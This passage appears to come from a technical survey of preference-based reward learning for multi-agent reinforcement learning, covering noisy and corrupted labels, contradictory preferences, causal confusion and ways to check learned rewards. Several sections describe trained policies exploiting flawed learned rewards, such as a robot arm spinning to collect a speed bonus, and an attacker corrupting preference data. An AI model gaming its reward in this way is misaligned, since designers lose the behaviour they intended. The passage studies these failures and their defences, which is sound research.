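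But a labeller may not have ranked the recordings by that score. If switching from A to B always gains a player exactly 1, whatever the other does, the score is the number of players who choose B. It is highest when both choose B and each earns 1, while the rankings favour both choosing A, where each earns 2. The designer can discover this score only from recordings in which the players' choices differ.

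## What happens when rankings are noisy, corrupted or contradictory?

Recordings that cover every relevant deviation are still misleading if their labels are wrong. Labellers may make random errors or consistently misjudge one kind of behaviour, and someone may tamper with the data. Even labellers who make no mistakes can disagree in ways that no single reward function can reproduce.

### Random errors shrink the gaps

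Suppose a labeller prefers trajectory B to trajectory A 90% of the time, and a fault in the recording software then flips 20% of the labels at random. B is recorded as the winner if the labeller chose B and the label was not flipped (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), or if the labeller chose A and the label was flipped (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02), so B's share of the labels is 0.74. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a share of 0.90 implies a return gap of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, but 0.74 implies only ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. B still ranks above A, but the estimated return gap is about half the true one.

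Enough comparisons recover the correct order at any flip rate below 50%, but the gaps between returns are distorted because flips shrink large gaps more than small ones. If B beats A by 2.2 and C beats B by 2.2, then C beats A by 4.4. After the flips, these gaps appear to be 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34. No set of returns fits all three exactly, because the first two add up to 2.1, not 1.34.

This distortion matters when a team trains on the sum of several reward models, as in MAGPIE. Suppose one trajectory earns 2.2 more reward than another for agent 1 and 1.5 less for agent 2, so the team gains 0.7. If 20% of the labels for agent 1 are flipped and those for agent 2 are correct, the learned gain for agent 1 is only 1.05, and the learned sum is 0.45 lower for the better trajectory than for the other. Training would discourage the better trajectory, although each agent's own model ranks the two correctly.

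A designer who knows the flip rate can undo the effect: (0.74 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.9. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loss that makes this correction during training. For a flip rate ε, it is:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

The division also magnifies chance variation, by a factor of five at a flip rate of 40%. At 50%, the rankings contain no signal to recover. In practice the rate is rarely known, and it may differ between kinds of pairs.

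A high error rate isn't always harmful. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from what a perfectly consistent labeller would have chosen. The trend predicted by the theory still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. Under this model, errors occur mostly in close pairs, and their frequency indicates how close each pair is.

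### Errors with a pattern can reverse the order

Suppose a labeller watching robot football is distracted by the attackers and gets 60% of the labels wrong when two recordings differ mainly in their defending. A true preference of 0.90 for the better defence then appears in the labels as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42, which gives an inferred reward gap of −0.32. The reward model therefore assigns a higher reward to the worse defence, and collecting more labels only reduces the uncertainty around this wrong estimate. If such pairs make up a tenth of the data and all other labels are correct, the overall error rate is just 6%.

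Asking several people helps only if they make different mistakes. If three labellers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if all three misjudge the defending because they are watching the attackers, a majority vote won't correct the error.

### Experiments with wrong labels

In an early test from the 2019 T-REX study, Brown and colleagues sorted nine recordings of the one-legged robot Hopper by true return, then randomly swapped neighbours in the list. T-REX tolerated up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order, or roughly five of 36. The test was fairly mild, because swapping neighbours mostly misorders recordings of similar quality.

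The researchers also paid crowd workers to compare the Atari recordings. They collected six labels per pair, used the most common answer, and dropped pairs where the vote was tied or the most common answer was "Not Sure". The remaining labels were only 63% to 88% accurate. With these labels, T-REX did better than the demonstrator in five of the eight games, compared with seven when the rankings were correct.

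More recent experiments add errors at fixed rates. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, flipped labels in human-labelled datasets of 100 to 500 pairs and then trained policies offline. Their own method, SARA, builds a common representation of all the preferred segments and rewards behaviour for resembling it, so a few mislabelled segments have little influence. They compared it with a Bradley–Terry reward model, the same model trained without its worst-fitting labels, and DPPO, which learns a policy without a reward model. These are the average scores over six simulated robot datasets:

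| Method | No added errors | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SARA | 77.8 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 70.7 |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 76.8 | 77.0 | 67.0 | 61.2 |
| Same model, worst-fitting labels dropped | 75.4 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 64.4 |
| DPPO | 69.5 | 68.2 | 55.3 | 51.7 |

An added error rate of 10% did little harm on average, but at 20% the ordinary reward model lost about ten points and DPPO about 14. SARA was the most stable. Results varied widely between datasets. Every method scored above 108 with up to 20% added errors on a dataset with many expert recordings of a walking robot, but DPPO fell from 108 to 29 on another. The researchers report that SARA's advantage is statistically significant over 24 combinations of dataset and error rate, but these combinations aren't independent because they come from only six datasets.

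Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared random errors with errors that follow a pattern. One of their patterns flips the labels of pairs to which the reward model currently gives nearly equal returns. The agents trained with RIME, a method that looks for labels the reward model finds implausible and filters or reverses them. The table shows average final returns over five runs on two simulated robots:

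| Robot and type of error | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah, random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| HalfCheetah, uncertain pairs | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Walker, random | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| Walker, uncertain pairs | 918 | 674 | 498 | 113 |

On HalfCheetah, errors on uncertain pairs did much more damage than random errors. RIME can hardly detect errors on uncertain pairs, because neither label is implausible when the reward model rates two trajectories as equal. On Walker, they did no more harm than random errors at most of the error rates. At an error rate of 10%, patterned errors led to lower returns than random ones in 20 of the 24 combinations of three robots and eight patterns, though many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

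Li and colleagues also found that RIME was often not the best method. At least one of three methods without a filter beat it in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah and 56% on the four-legged robot. RIME still came first in 44% of cases on the robot, more than the 25% expected of an average method among four.

The researchers then used vision-language models as labellers. The smallest one got 45.8% of the labels wrong in a pole-balancing task, yet the agent reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. Most of the model's mistakes were between images that looked alike, and confusing two almost identical pole angles does little harm. Similar images were a bigger problem in a task where a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal, because the goal sometimes hid the ball. Even the largest model got 29.6% of the labels wrong there, and no agent solved the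 task.

Error rates are hard to compare, partly because studies define them differently. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half the labels for a language-model reward model with random ones, and the model's benchmark score fell from 0.843 to 0.757. A random label still favors the better response about half the time, so only around a quarter of all the labels favored the worse one.

Human labels can be worse than simulated ones. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human labels contradicted the true reward in 60% of pairs in one robot-hand dataset and 55% in another. The paper describes this as noise, but independent mistakes by labellers trying to follow the true reward wouldn't push the rate above 50%. The labellers may have been close to guessing, or judging something the reward function doesn't measure. In the second case, correcting their labels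 to match the reward would remove the information the designer wanted from them.

None of these recent experiments trained a team of agents, and the multi-agent evidence is thin. In a test on simulated boats with 10% of the labels wrong, Kim and colleagues measured how well the reward models predicted preferences, not how the boats behaved after training with those models. The MAGPIE experiments used random team labels to simulate an overwhelmed labeller, but didn't vary the error rate.

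Single-agent results may not carry over to multi-agent settings, partly because labeling each agent separately creates more chances for error. If each label is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, all the labels for a pair of trajectories are right 73% of the time with three agents and 35% with ten.

### When someone tampers with the data

Nika and colleagues study the worst case in theory. An attacker inspects the whole dataset and rewrites up to a fraction ε of the comparisons, including the trajectories if that does more damage. The defence has four steps:

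1. Fit a reward function for each agent, leaving out the samples that fit worst.
2. Work out which other reward functions are still plausible, given the possible corruption.
3. Estimate the largest plausible Nash gap of each joint policy, using a regression method that tolerates some corrupted samples.
4. Choose the joint policy for which this gap is smallest.

Trimming removes labels that are highly inconsistent with the rest. An attacker can still make plausible changes that trimming does not remove, so some of the damage remains no matter how much data the designer collects.

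Ignoring constants and sampling error, the bound on the Nash gap is almost proportional to nε under uniform coverage, where n is the number of agents and ε is the fraction of corrupted data. Under unilateral coverage, which requires only an equilibrium and the deviations from it by one agent at a time, the bound is proportional to n√ε. With 1% corruption, ε is 0.01 and √ε is 0.1, so the second expression is ten times larger. Reducing corruption to 0.25% divides the first by four but the second only by two. It is an open question whether a better method could improve on the square root.

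Weaker coverage makes an attack easier because an attacker needs to corrupt fewer comparisons to misrepresent a rare deviation. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comparisons show what happens when agent 1 alone abandons the plan. An attacker who controls 1% of the samples can rewrite all 100 and make a profitable deviation look unprofitable. The uniform-coverage theorem excludes this case because it requires coverage of at least five times the corrupted fraction. Under unilateral coverage, the bound instead grows as the relevant behaviour becomes rarer.

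The tenfold difference concerns only how the bounds depend on ε, so it doesn't determine which bound is smaller. The full uniform-coverage bound also contains a factor of e^H, where H is the number of steps in an episode, which the paper's summary of results omits. For a 25-step episode, this factor is about 72 billion, which makes the bound too large to be useful. The corresponding factor under unilateral coverage is H^2.5, or 3,125, multiplied by a term that depends on the number of features.

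Both bounds grow in proportion to the number of agents, mainly because the Nash gap sums what each agent could gain by deviating. If each agent could gain 0.1, the gap is 0.3 for three agents and 0.6 for six, even though no agent has a stronger incentive to deviate.

The main practical obstacle is computation, because the method has to estimate the gap for every joint policy. Ten agents with five actions each, in a game with two states and three steps, have 5⁶⁰ (about 10⁴²) joint policies, even without randomisation. Nika and colleagues avoid this search by settling for a coarse correlated equilibrium. At each step of the game, the agents repeatedly shift probability towards actions that have done well, and their average behaviour approaches such an equilibrium. The running time is manageable in theory, and the bound keeps the same n√ε term but adds another that shrinks as the agents repeat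 the process.

But this equilibrium depends on what an agent would gain on average by committing to an action in advance, and even random errors distort that average. Suppose an agent that commits to one action would gain 1 in three-quarters of cases and lose 3.5 in the rest. It would lose 0.125 on average, so it has no reason to commit. If 20% of the labels are flipped and nobody corrects for this, the gain appears to be 0.57 and the loss 1.28. The agent then appears to gain 0.11 on average by committing, which makes the equilibrium look unstable when it is in fact stable.

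Nika and colleagues leave experiments to future work. Their theory also assumes that rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, so it doesn't cover the neural reward models used in most of the experiments on teams.

A designer who knows which labeller supplied each label can learn a trust value for each labeller together with one shared reward, as Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) do in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*. They multiply the difference between two trajectories' predicted returns by this value before applying the Bradley–Terry formula. A value near zero gives the labels little effect. A negative value reverses them, which makes labels from someone who is always wrong as useful as labels from someone who is always right.

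The labels alone can't show which group of labellers is right, since reversing the reward and all the trust values leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The method therefore needs reliable labellers to outnumber adversarial ones. In simulations where they did, it found the right direction for the reward about 99% of the time. On four single-agent robot tasks, it did better than methods that filter individual labels.

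When players have opposed interests, reversing labels can destroy correct information. In matching pennies, for example, the two players honestly rank the outcomes in opposite orders, so a method that assumes one shared reward would treat one of them as an adversary.

### When the majority goes in a circle

Suppose three agents receive these payoffs in three trajectories, and each ranks the trajectories by its own payoff:

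| | Trajectory A | Trajectory B | Trajectory C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose agents 1 and 3 prefer trajectory A to B, agents 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and agents 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, but together the majorities form a cycle. No reward function can reproduce this cycle, even with more data or a larger neural network, because it would have to give A a higher return than B, B a higher return than C, and C a higher return than A.

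A Bradley–Terry model trained with equal weight on the three majority labels gives all three trajectories the same return. This happens to match the total payoffs here, which are all 6. If agent 1's payoff in A were 30 instead of 3, A's total would be much higher, but the rankings and the cycle would stay the same because rankings don't include the size of payoff differences.

One person's preferences can also be inconsistent. Rajaram and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people's preferences can form cycles. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) suggest that standards change as an agent learns, so a viewer who first rewards exploration may later penalise it. Using feedback from 50 people, they compare behaviour only within windows of about five seconds, treat small rating differences as ties, and combine the evaluators' separate reward models by voting. The windows reduce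 contradictions caused by changing standards, but the voting can still produce a cycle when people want different things.

### When one number is not enough

Even a single consistent labeller may be unable to rank every pair of trajectories. Suppose a team of warehouse robots delivers ten parcels with three collisions in one episode, and six parcels with no collisions in another. A labeller who values both speed and safety may decline to say which episode is better.

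Recording this answer as a tie would be a mistake. Suppose the team in the first episode had delivered 11 parcels with the same three collisions. That episode would clearly be better than the original, so a single reward that tied the original with the collision-free episode would have to score the new one higher than both. But the labeller may still decline to choose between the new episode and the collision-free one, because one more parcel doesn't settle how many parcels a collision is worth.

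Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let the labeller answer "incomparable" as well as "better", "worse" or "equal". They fit one reward per objective, all at the same time. The labeller is most likely to answer "better" when one trajectory has a large advantage on every objective, and "incomparable" when each trajectory has a large advantage on a different objective.

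The extra answer can make the model harder to train. The researchers prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves in this way has a convex loss, so training may stop short of the best fit. With two objectives, ideal data determine the rewards except for which objective is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of rewards fit equally well, although the sum of the objectives is the same in all of them. The designer must also know the number of objectives in advance.

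This limits what one observer could learn about a mixed-motive game by treating each agent's welfare as an objective. With three agents, an "incomparable" label would show that their interests conflict, but not fully which agents each trajectory favours. Asking about each agent separately provides that information.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate reward model for each of several teachers who want different things from one agent. Suppose one teacher values three policies at 10, 7 and 2, and another values them at 2, 7 and 10. If each teacher always prefers the policy they value more, their labels conflict on every pair. A single reward model trained on all the labels would treat the three policies as equal and miss that the second has the highest total value, 14 compared with 12 for each of the others. Two separate models can preserve each teacher's preferences.

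LEMUR then trains a set of policies, each with different weights on the teachers' rewards, and lets the people concerned choose among them. On four simulated tasks, it came closer to the performance of agents trained on the true rewards than the comparison methods did, including those that merged the conflicting feedback. The experiments used simulated teachers and trained only one agent.

Learning a separate reward for each person preserves their disagreement but doesn't resolve it. A designer still has to decide how much each person's reward counts, and even equal weights are ambiguous because the reward models have arbitrary scales. With several agents, the designer must also choose whether to train each agent on its own reward or on a weighted sum. In the prisoner's dilemma, this choice determines whether the agents defect or cooperate.

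## Can a reward fit the rankings and still train the wrong behaviour?

Correct and consistent labels can still leave several rewards to choose from. Suppose two agents harvest apples in three episodes, and a labeller ranks episode A above B and B above C. The agents leave 12 apples on the tree and eat 6 in episode A, leave 8 and eat 4 in B, and leave 2 and eat 1 in C. Here are three rewards, each calculated at the end of an episode:

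| Reward | Return in A | Return in B | Return in C | What agents learn to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 per apple left | 12 | 8 | 2 | Eat nothing |
| 2 per apple eaten | 12 | 8 | 2 | Eat as much as possible before the episode ends |
| 2 per apple left, minus 2 per apple eaten | 12 | 8 | 2 | Eat nothing |

Each episode has the same return under all three rewards, so the cross-entropy and margin losses are also the same, and more labels for these episodes wouldn't help tell the rewards apart. The first outcome is plausible, because some of the rewards that Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues fitted produced agents that saved the apples and hardly ate. A fourth episode with 14 apples left and 2 eaten would help, because its returns under the three rewards are 14, 4 and 24. If the labeller ranks it below B, only the second reward still fits.

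### Which differences between rewards matter

Two rewards can also differ harmlessly. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward would go unnoticed even with unlimited data, and which would alter the best policy. Their results are for a single agent, and the table simplifies some of them:

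| Change to the reward | Ranking of whole trajectories | Best policy in the same environment | Best policy in a changed environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply it by a positive number | Same | Same | Same |
| Potential shaping | Same | Same | Same |
| Stretch the gaps between returns but keep their order | Same | May change | May change |
| Change the reward for events that can't happen | Same | Same | May change |
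| Shift reward between possible next states but keep the average | May change | Same | May change |

Potential shaping gives every state a number, its potential, and adds γ × new potential − old potential to the reward for each move. Suppose the potential is 10 beside the tree and 0 elsewhere, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent that reaches the tree on its first step and stays there receives an extra 9, then loses 1 on every later step. After discounting, those losses add up to 9, so the return of the endless trajectory doesn't change. A segment that ends when the agent arrives includes the bonus but none of the losses. Comparing segments can therefore reveal differences between reward functions that comparing whole trajectories would miss.

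Stretching the gaps between returns can change which policy is better when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a cautious policy always leaves 8 apples, and a risky one leaves 12 or 2 with equal probability. If each outcome's return equals the number of apples left, the risky policy averages 7 and the cautious one is better. If the return for 12 apples rises to 20, the outcomes are ranked the same, but the risky policy averages 11 and is now better. Skalse and colleagues conclude that even error-free rankings contain too little information for environments where outcomes depend on chance.

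One solution is to have the labeller compare gambles. If the returns are 12, 8 and 2 apples, the labeller would prefer a gamble between 12 and 2 to a certain 8 when the chance of getting 12 is above 60%. If the returns are 20, 8 and 2, the chance of getting 20 only has to be above one-third. Skalse and colleagues prove that a complete set of such preferences is enough to find the best policy in that environment.

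### Why the units matter

Multiplying a reward by ten is harmless only if the agent trains on that reward alone. In a hybrid reward like the one Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used, it changes how much preserving counts relative to eating. The designer has to set that balance because the rankings don't determine it.

The reward's units are also arbitrary when researchers infer it from how people or agents play. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) estimates both the reward in a competitive game and how sensitive the players are to it. If an agent picks the better of two actions 73% of the time, the rewards for those actions could differ by 1, or they could differ by 10 and the agent could be a tenth as sensitive to them. The method gets a unique answer by fixing the overall size of the reward in advance.

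A designer could rescale all the agents' rewards to the same size before adding them up. This prevents one agent's reward model from dominating the total by accident, but it doesn't make the rewards comparable. If one agent stands to lose a single apple and another its whole harvest, rescaling could make the two losses count equally.

### How training exploits a learned reward

A reward model can rank the recorded trajectories well and still be a poor target for training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats how well a model ranks and how well it works as a training target as separate questions, because training changes the behaviour that the model has to score.

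Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, made the first systematic study of this problem, using single simulated robots. For each task, they took a policy trained on the true reward and made it act at random on anywhere from none to all of its steps. This gave them 324 varied episodes, or 52,326 pairs, which they labelled without error using the true reward. The reward model received all the relevant information. They then trained one set of policies on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

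| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a target with a two-joint arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failures came from the learned reward, not the policy training. In all three tasks, that reward scored the failing policy above the successful one, for example by 45.0 to 3.4 in the reaching task. There, the arm folded up and spun. Speed was weakly correlated with reward in the recordings, so the model learned to give a small reward for speed. By spinning faster than any recorded arm, the robot could make that speed reward large.

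In most recordings of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Moving the spoon further back therefore looked as good as moving it closer to the mouth, so the robot learned to carry it past the mouth towards the back of the head.

Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, where the model rewards something that accompanies good behaviour in the data but doesn't make it good. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy but didn't help with feeding, where the model had misused a relevant input.

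Missing information also caused failures. In another feeding experiment, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model's input included information about the food, and 4.0% when it didn't. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy with the same limited observations succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the missing information harmed the reward model much more than the policy. The same could happen in a team if an agent's reward model receives only that agent's observations.

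Learned rewards don't always fail this way. For a running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the reward model trained on the most data scored the better policy higher.

Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for moving away from the recorded behaviour. The penalty came from another learned model, which the agent could also exploit, so performance got worse.

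### Reasons and repairs

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for a robot arm that had to pick up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in the training data. When the researchers swapped the colours, the share of pairs ranked correctly fell from 98.0% to 54.0%. For a model that used camera images, it fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so a result this low means the model was mostly choosing by colour.

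The ReCouPLe method adds a short reason to each preference label, such as "the cube is larger". It divides the model's representation of a trajectory into a part that matches the reason and a part that doesn't. The matching part must account for the preference, and in the version that worked best here, the rest must give both trajectories the same score.

The researchers trained this version on the picking task and a second task in which the larger cube was blue. With the colours swapped, it ranked 82.0% of the picking pairs correctly without images and 70.7% from images. A model trained on the same two tasks without reasons ranked 60.0% correctly without images and 16.7% from images. When only a quarter of the pairs came with reasons, accuracy without images was still 78.3%. Extra comparisons barely helped the methods that ReCouPLe was tested against.

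In the apple example, a reason such as "they ate more" would be evidence against a reward based on the number of apples left. But Hwang and colleagues generated their reasons automatically, and people may give incomplete or mistaken ones. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) studies language models whose reward models favour features such as length or style, and tries to remove the misleading information without asking for reasons.

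*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, 2025) starts from a hand-written reward and uses comparisons to learn corrections to it. For example, a reward of 1 per apple eaten might need little more than a large penalty for eating the last apple. The method explores specifically to find transitions that need correcting. If the original reward is mostly right, correcting it should require less learning than building a whole reward from comparisons.

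### What changes when the co-players learn

With several agents, a reward can stop working when the other agents change their behaviour, even if the agent it describes keeps the same goals. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. One example is a ranger trying to deter a poacher.

Suppose the ranger patrols the eastern half of a forest on 50% of days. The poacher earns 1 in the west, and two possible rewards describe the east:

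| Poacher's reward in the east | Average with patrols on half the days | Trips to the east | Average with daily patrols | Trips to the east |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, or 0 if the ranger is there | 2 | 73% | 0 | 27% |
| 2, whether or not the ranger is there | 2 | 73% | 2 | 73% |

The percentages assume that the poacher chooses by the same logistic formula as a Bradley–Terry labeller. Records of the original patrols can't distinguish the two rewards, but daily patrols deter the poacher only under the first.

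Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no algorithm can reliably find a near-best strategy for the leader from the follower's responses to one fixed leader strategy, even with unlimited data. If the leader can vary its strategy to learn more, its shortfall from the best strategy shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of interactions. The theory covers two players who each make one decision per round, and assumes that the relevant features of the follower's reward are known.

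The variation also has to be large enough. If the ranger goes from patrolling on 50% of days to 51%, the poacher's average reward changes by only a hundredth of the loss from meeting the ranger. An error of 0.1 in measuring this change becomes an error of 10 in the estimated loss. Comparing no patrols with daily patrols would keep the error at 0.1.

Liu and Lin (2026) show in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* that if rivals' policies vary ten times less, the same precision takes about 100 times as much data when each rival affects the payoff separately, and about 10,000 times as much when the payoff depends on what two rivals do together. In their airline data, Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 observations of routes it shared with American. Even the most easily measured effect of Southwest on American's payoffs had an interval about six times as wide as the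 range of observed behaviour. Trained agents may create a similar problem once their policies settle and their recordings become nearly identical.

### Rewards that fit the play but change the game

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, has a further difficulty in games. In *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025) estimate the value of each agent's actions, averaged over what the other agents do. Their method often performed several times better than earlier methods, but the estimates constrain the reward only on average.

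In one test game, agents earn 1 for a gem of their own colour. A purple gem is worth 6, but only if both agents stand on purple gems at the same time. Suppose that when one agent stands on a purple gem, its partner does too half the time. Standing on a purple gem is then worth 3 on average, so a reward that gives 3 whatever the partner does would fit the rankings as well as the true reward. An agent trained on that reward would wait on a purple gem alone.

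Rankings can avoid this mistake, because a labeller can compare an episode in which both agents reach purple gems with an episode in which only one agent does. For this to work, the reward model must take the partner's position as an input, and the recordings must include both cases.

Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a reward can also fit the observed play but change the game's equilibria. Their example is the stag hunt, in which two players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Suppose the only observation is that both hunt the stag. The table shows one version of the true game and two other rewards that fit the observation:

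| Reward | Both hunt stag | Stag hunter, hare hunter | Both hunt hare | Equilibria in fixed choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True game | 3 each | 0, 0 | 1 each | Both stag, both hare |
| First alternative | 2 each | 0, 0 | −1 each | Both stag |
| Second alternative | 2 each | −1, 2 | −10 each | Both stag, one of each |

The first alternative removes an equilibrium, and the second replaces that equilibrium with two new ones, because either player can be the one who hunts the hare. Each player's ranking of all the outcomes would rule out both alternatives, but rankings of only the episodes in which both players hunt the stag would not.

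Freihaut and Ramponi avoid the worst of these cases by assuming that players randomise in a way that leaves only one equilibrium. Even then, one can generally learn from demonstrations only the rewards averaged over the other player's actions. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions under which play in a competitive game determines the reward uniquely. When those conditions don't hold, its method returns a set of plausible rewards.

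A good result therefore doesn't prove that the learned reward is right. A bad result may only mean that the agents settled on the poorer equilibrium, in which both hunt hares.

### How to check a learned reward

The easiest check is to hold back some of the rankings and test whether the reward model predicts them. This can reveal a model that has memorised its training pairs, but it misses any misleading pattern that the held-back pairs share with the training data. All three of Tien and colleagues' failed rewards passed this check. A harder test deliberately breaks likely patterns, as Hwang and colleagues did by swapping the colours. For a team, the designer could hold back episodes with unfamiliar co-players. Such tests cover only the patterns that the designer thinks of.

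In a simulator, researchers can compare the learned reward directly with the true one, but the result depends on which situations they compare. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between the two rewards, where lower is better. A larger network did slightly better than a smaller one on the recorded behaviour (0.210 against 0.233), but worse on the behaviour that appeared during policy training (0.707 against 0.598).

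Another check is to measure outcomes that weren't used to make the labels. If the labels depend only on how many apples are left, counting the apples eaten would expose agents that never eat. This check misses harms that nobody measures, and it can miss weaknesses that appear only with different co-players. Freihaut and Ramponi's Nash imitation gap addresses the second problem by measuring the most that any one agent could gain by changing its policy alone. But it requires the true rewards, and it is zero even at a poor equilibrium, such as both players hunting hares in a stag hunt.

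Real data often come without a true reward. In *Multi-agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variables*, Gruver, Song and colleagues (2020) inferred rewards from recordings of motorway traffic and of aircraft near airports. They checked the rewards by plotting them and comparing the resulting trajectories with the real ones. The simulated cars were about 5 metres from the real cars on average. This match suggests that the model can predict similar traffic, but a different reward might produce the same trajectories on these roads and different ones on a new road layout.

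Designers can also inspect what the model rewards. Tien and colleagues calculated how the learned reward changed with each input, and found the small bonus for speed and the preference for moving the spoon backwards. They already knew the policies had failed, which made the errors easier to recognise. With a neural network, an input's effect can differ between situations, so inspecting recorded behaviour may miss an error that appears elsewhere.

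A weighted sum is easier to read, but its weights can still mislead. The best reward in Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues' apple study used six features:

- the number of apples left
- each agent's distance from the nearest apple (two features)
- the difference between those distances
- the density of apples around each agent (two features)

The researchers warn against judging a feature's importance by the size of its weight. A weight of 0.1 on a feature that ranges from 0 to 16 can change the reward by 1.6, which is more than a weight of 1 can on a feature that ranges from 0 to 1. They suggest that the negative weight on the difference between the two agents' distances to the apples may reflect complementary roles. But the same weight would also favour agents standing side by side, equally close to the apples.

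The most direct check is to have a labeller rank the trained agents' behaviour. A labeller comparing the spinning arm with one that reached the target would notice the problem immediately, and the new label could help correct the reward. One correction may not be enough, because the next policy can exploit a different error. Tien and colleagues added ten new trajectories in each of 50 rounds and continued training the reward model and the policy. The policy still performed poorly, although the reward model continued to rank test pairs accurately.

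New rankings also cover only what the current agents do together, so the designer would have to add a greedy agent to test how the reward scores its behaviour.
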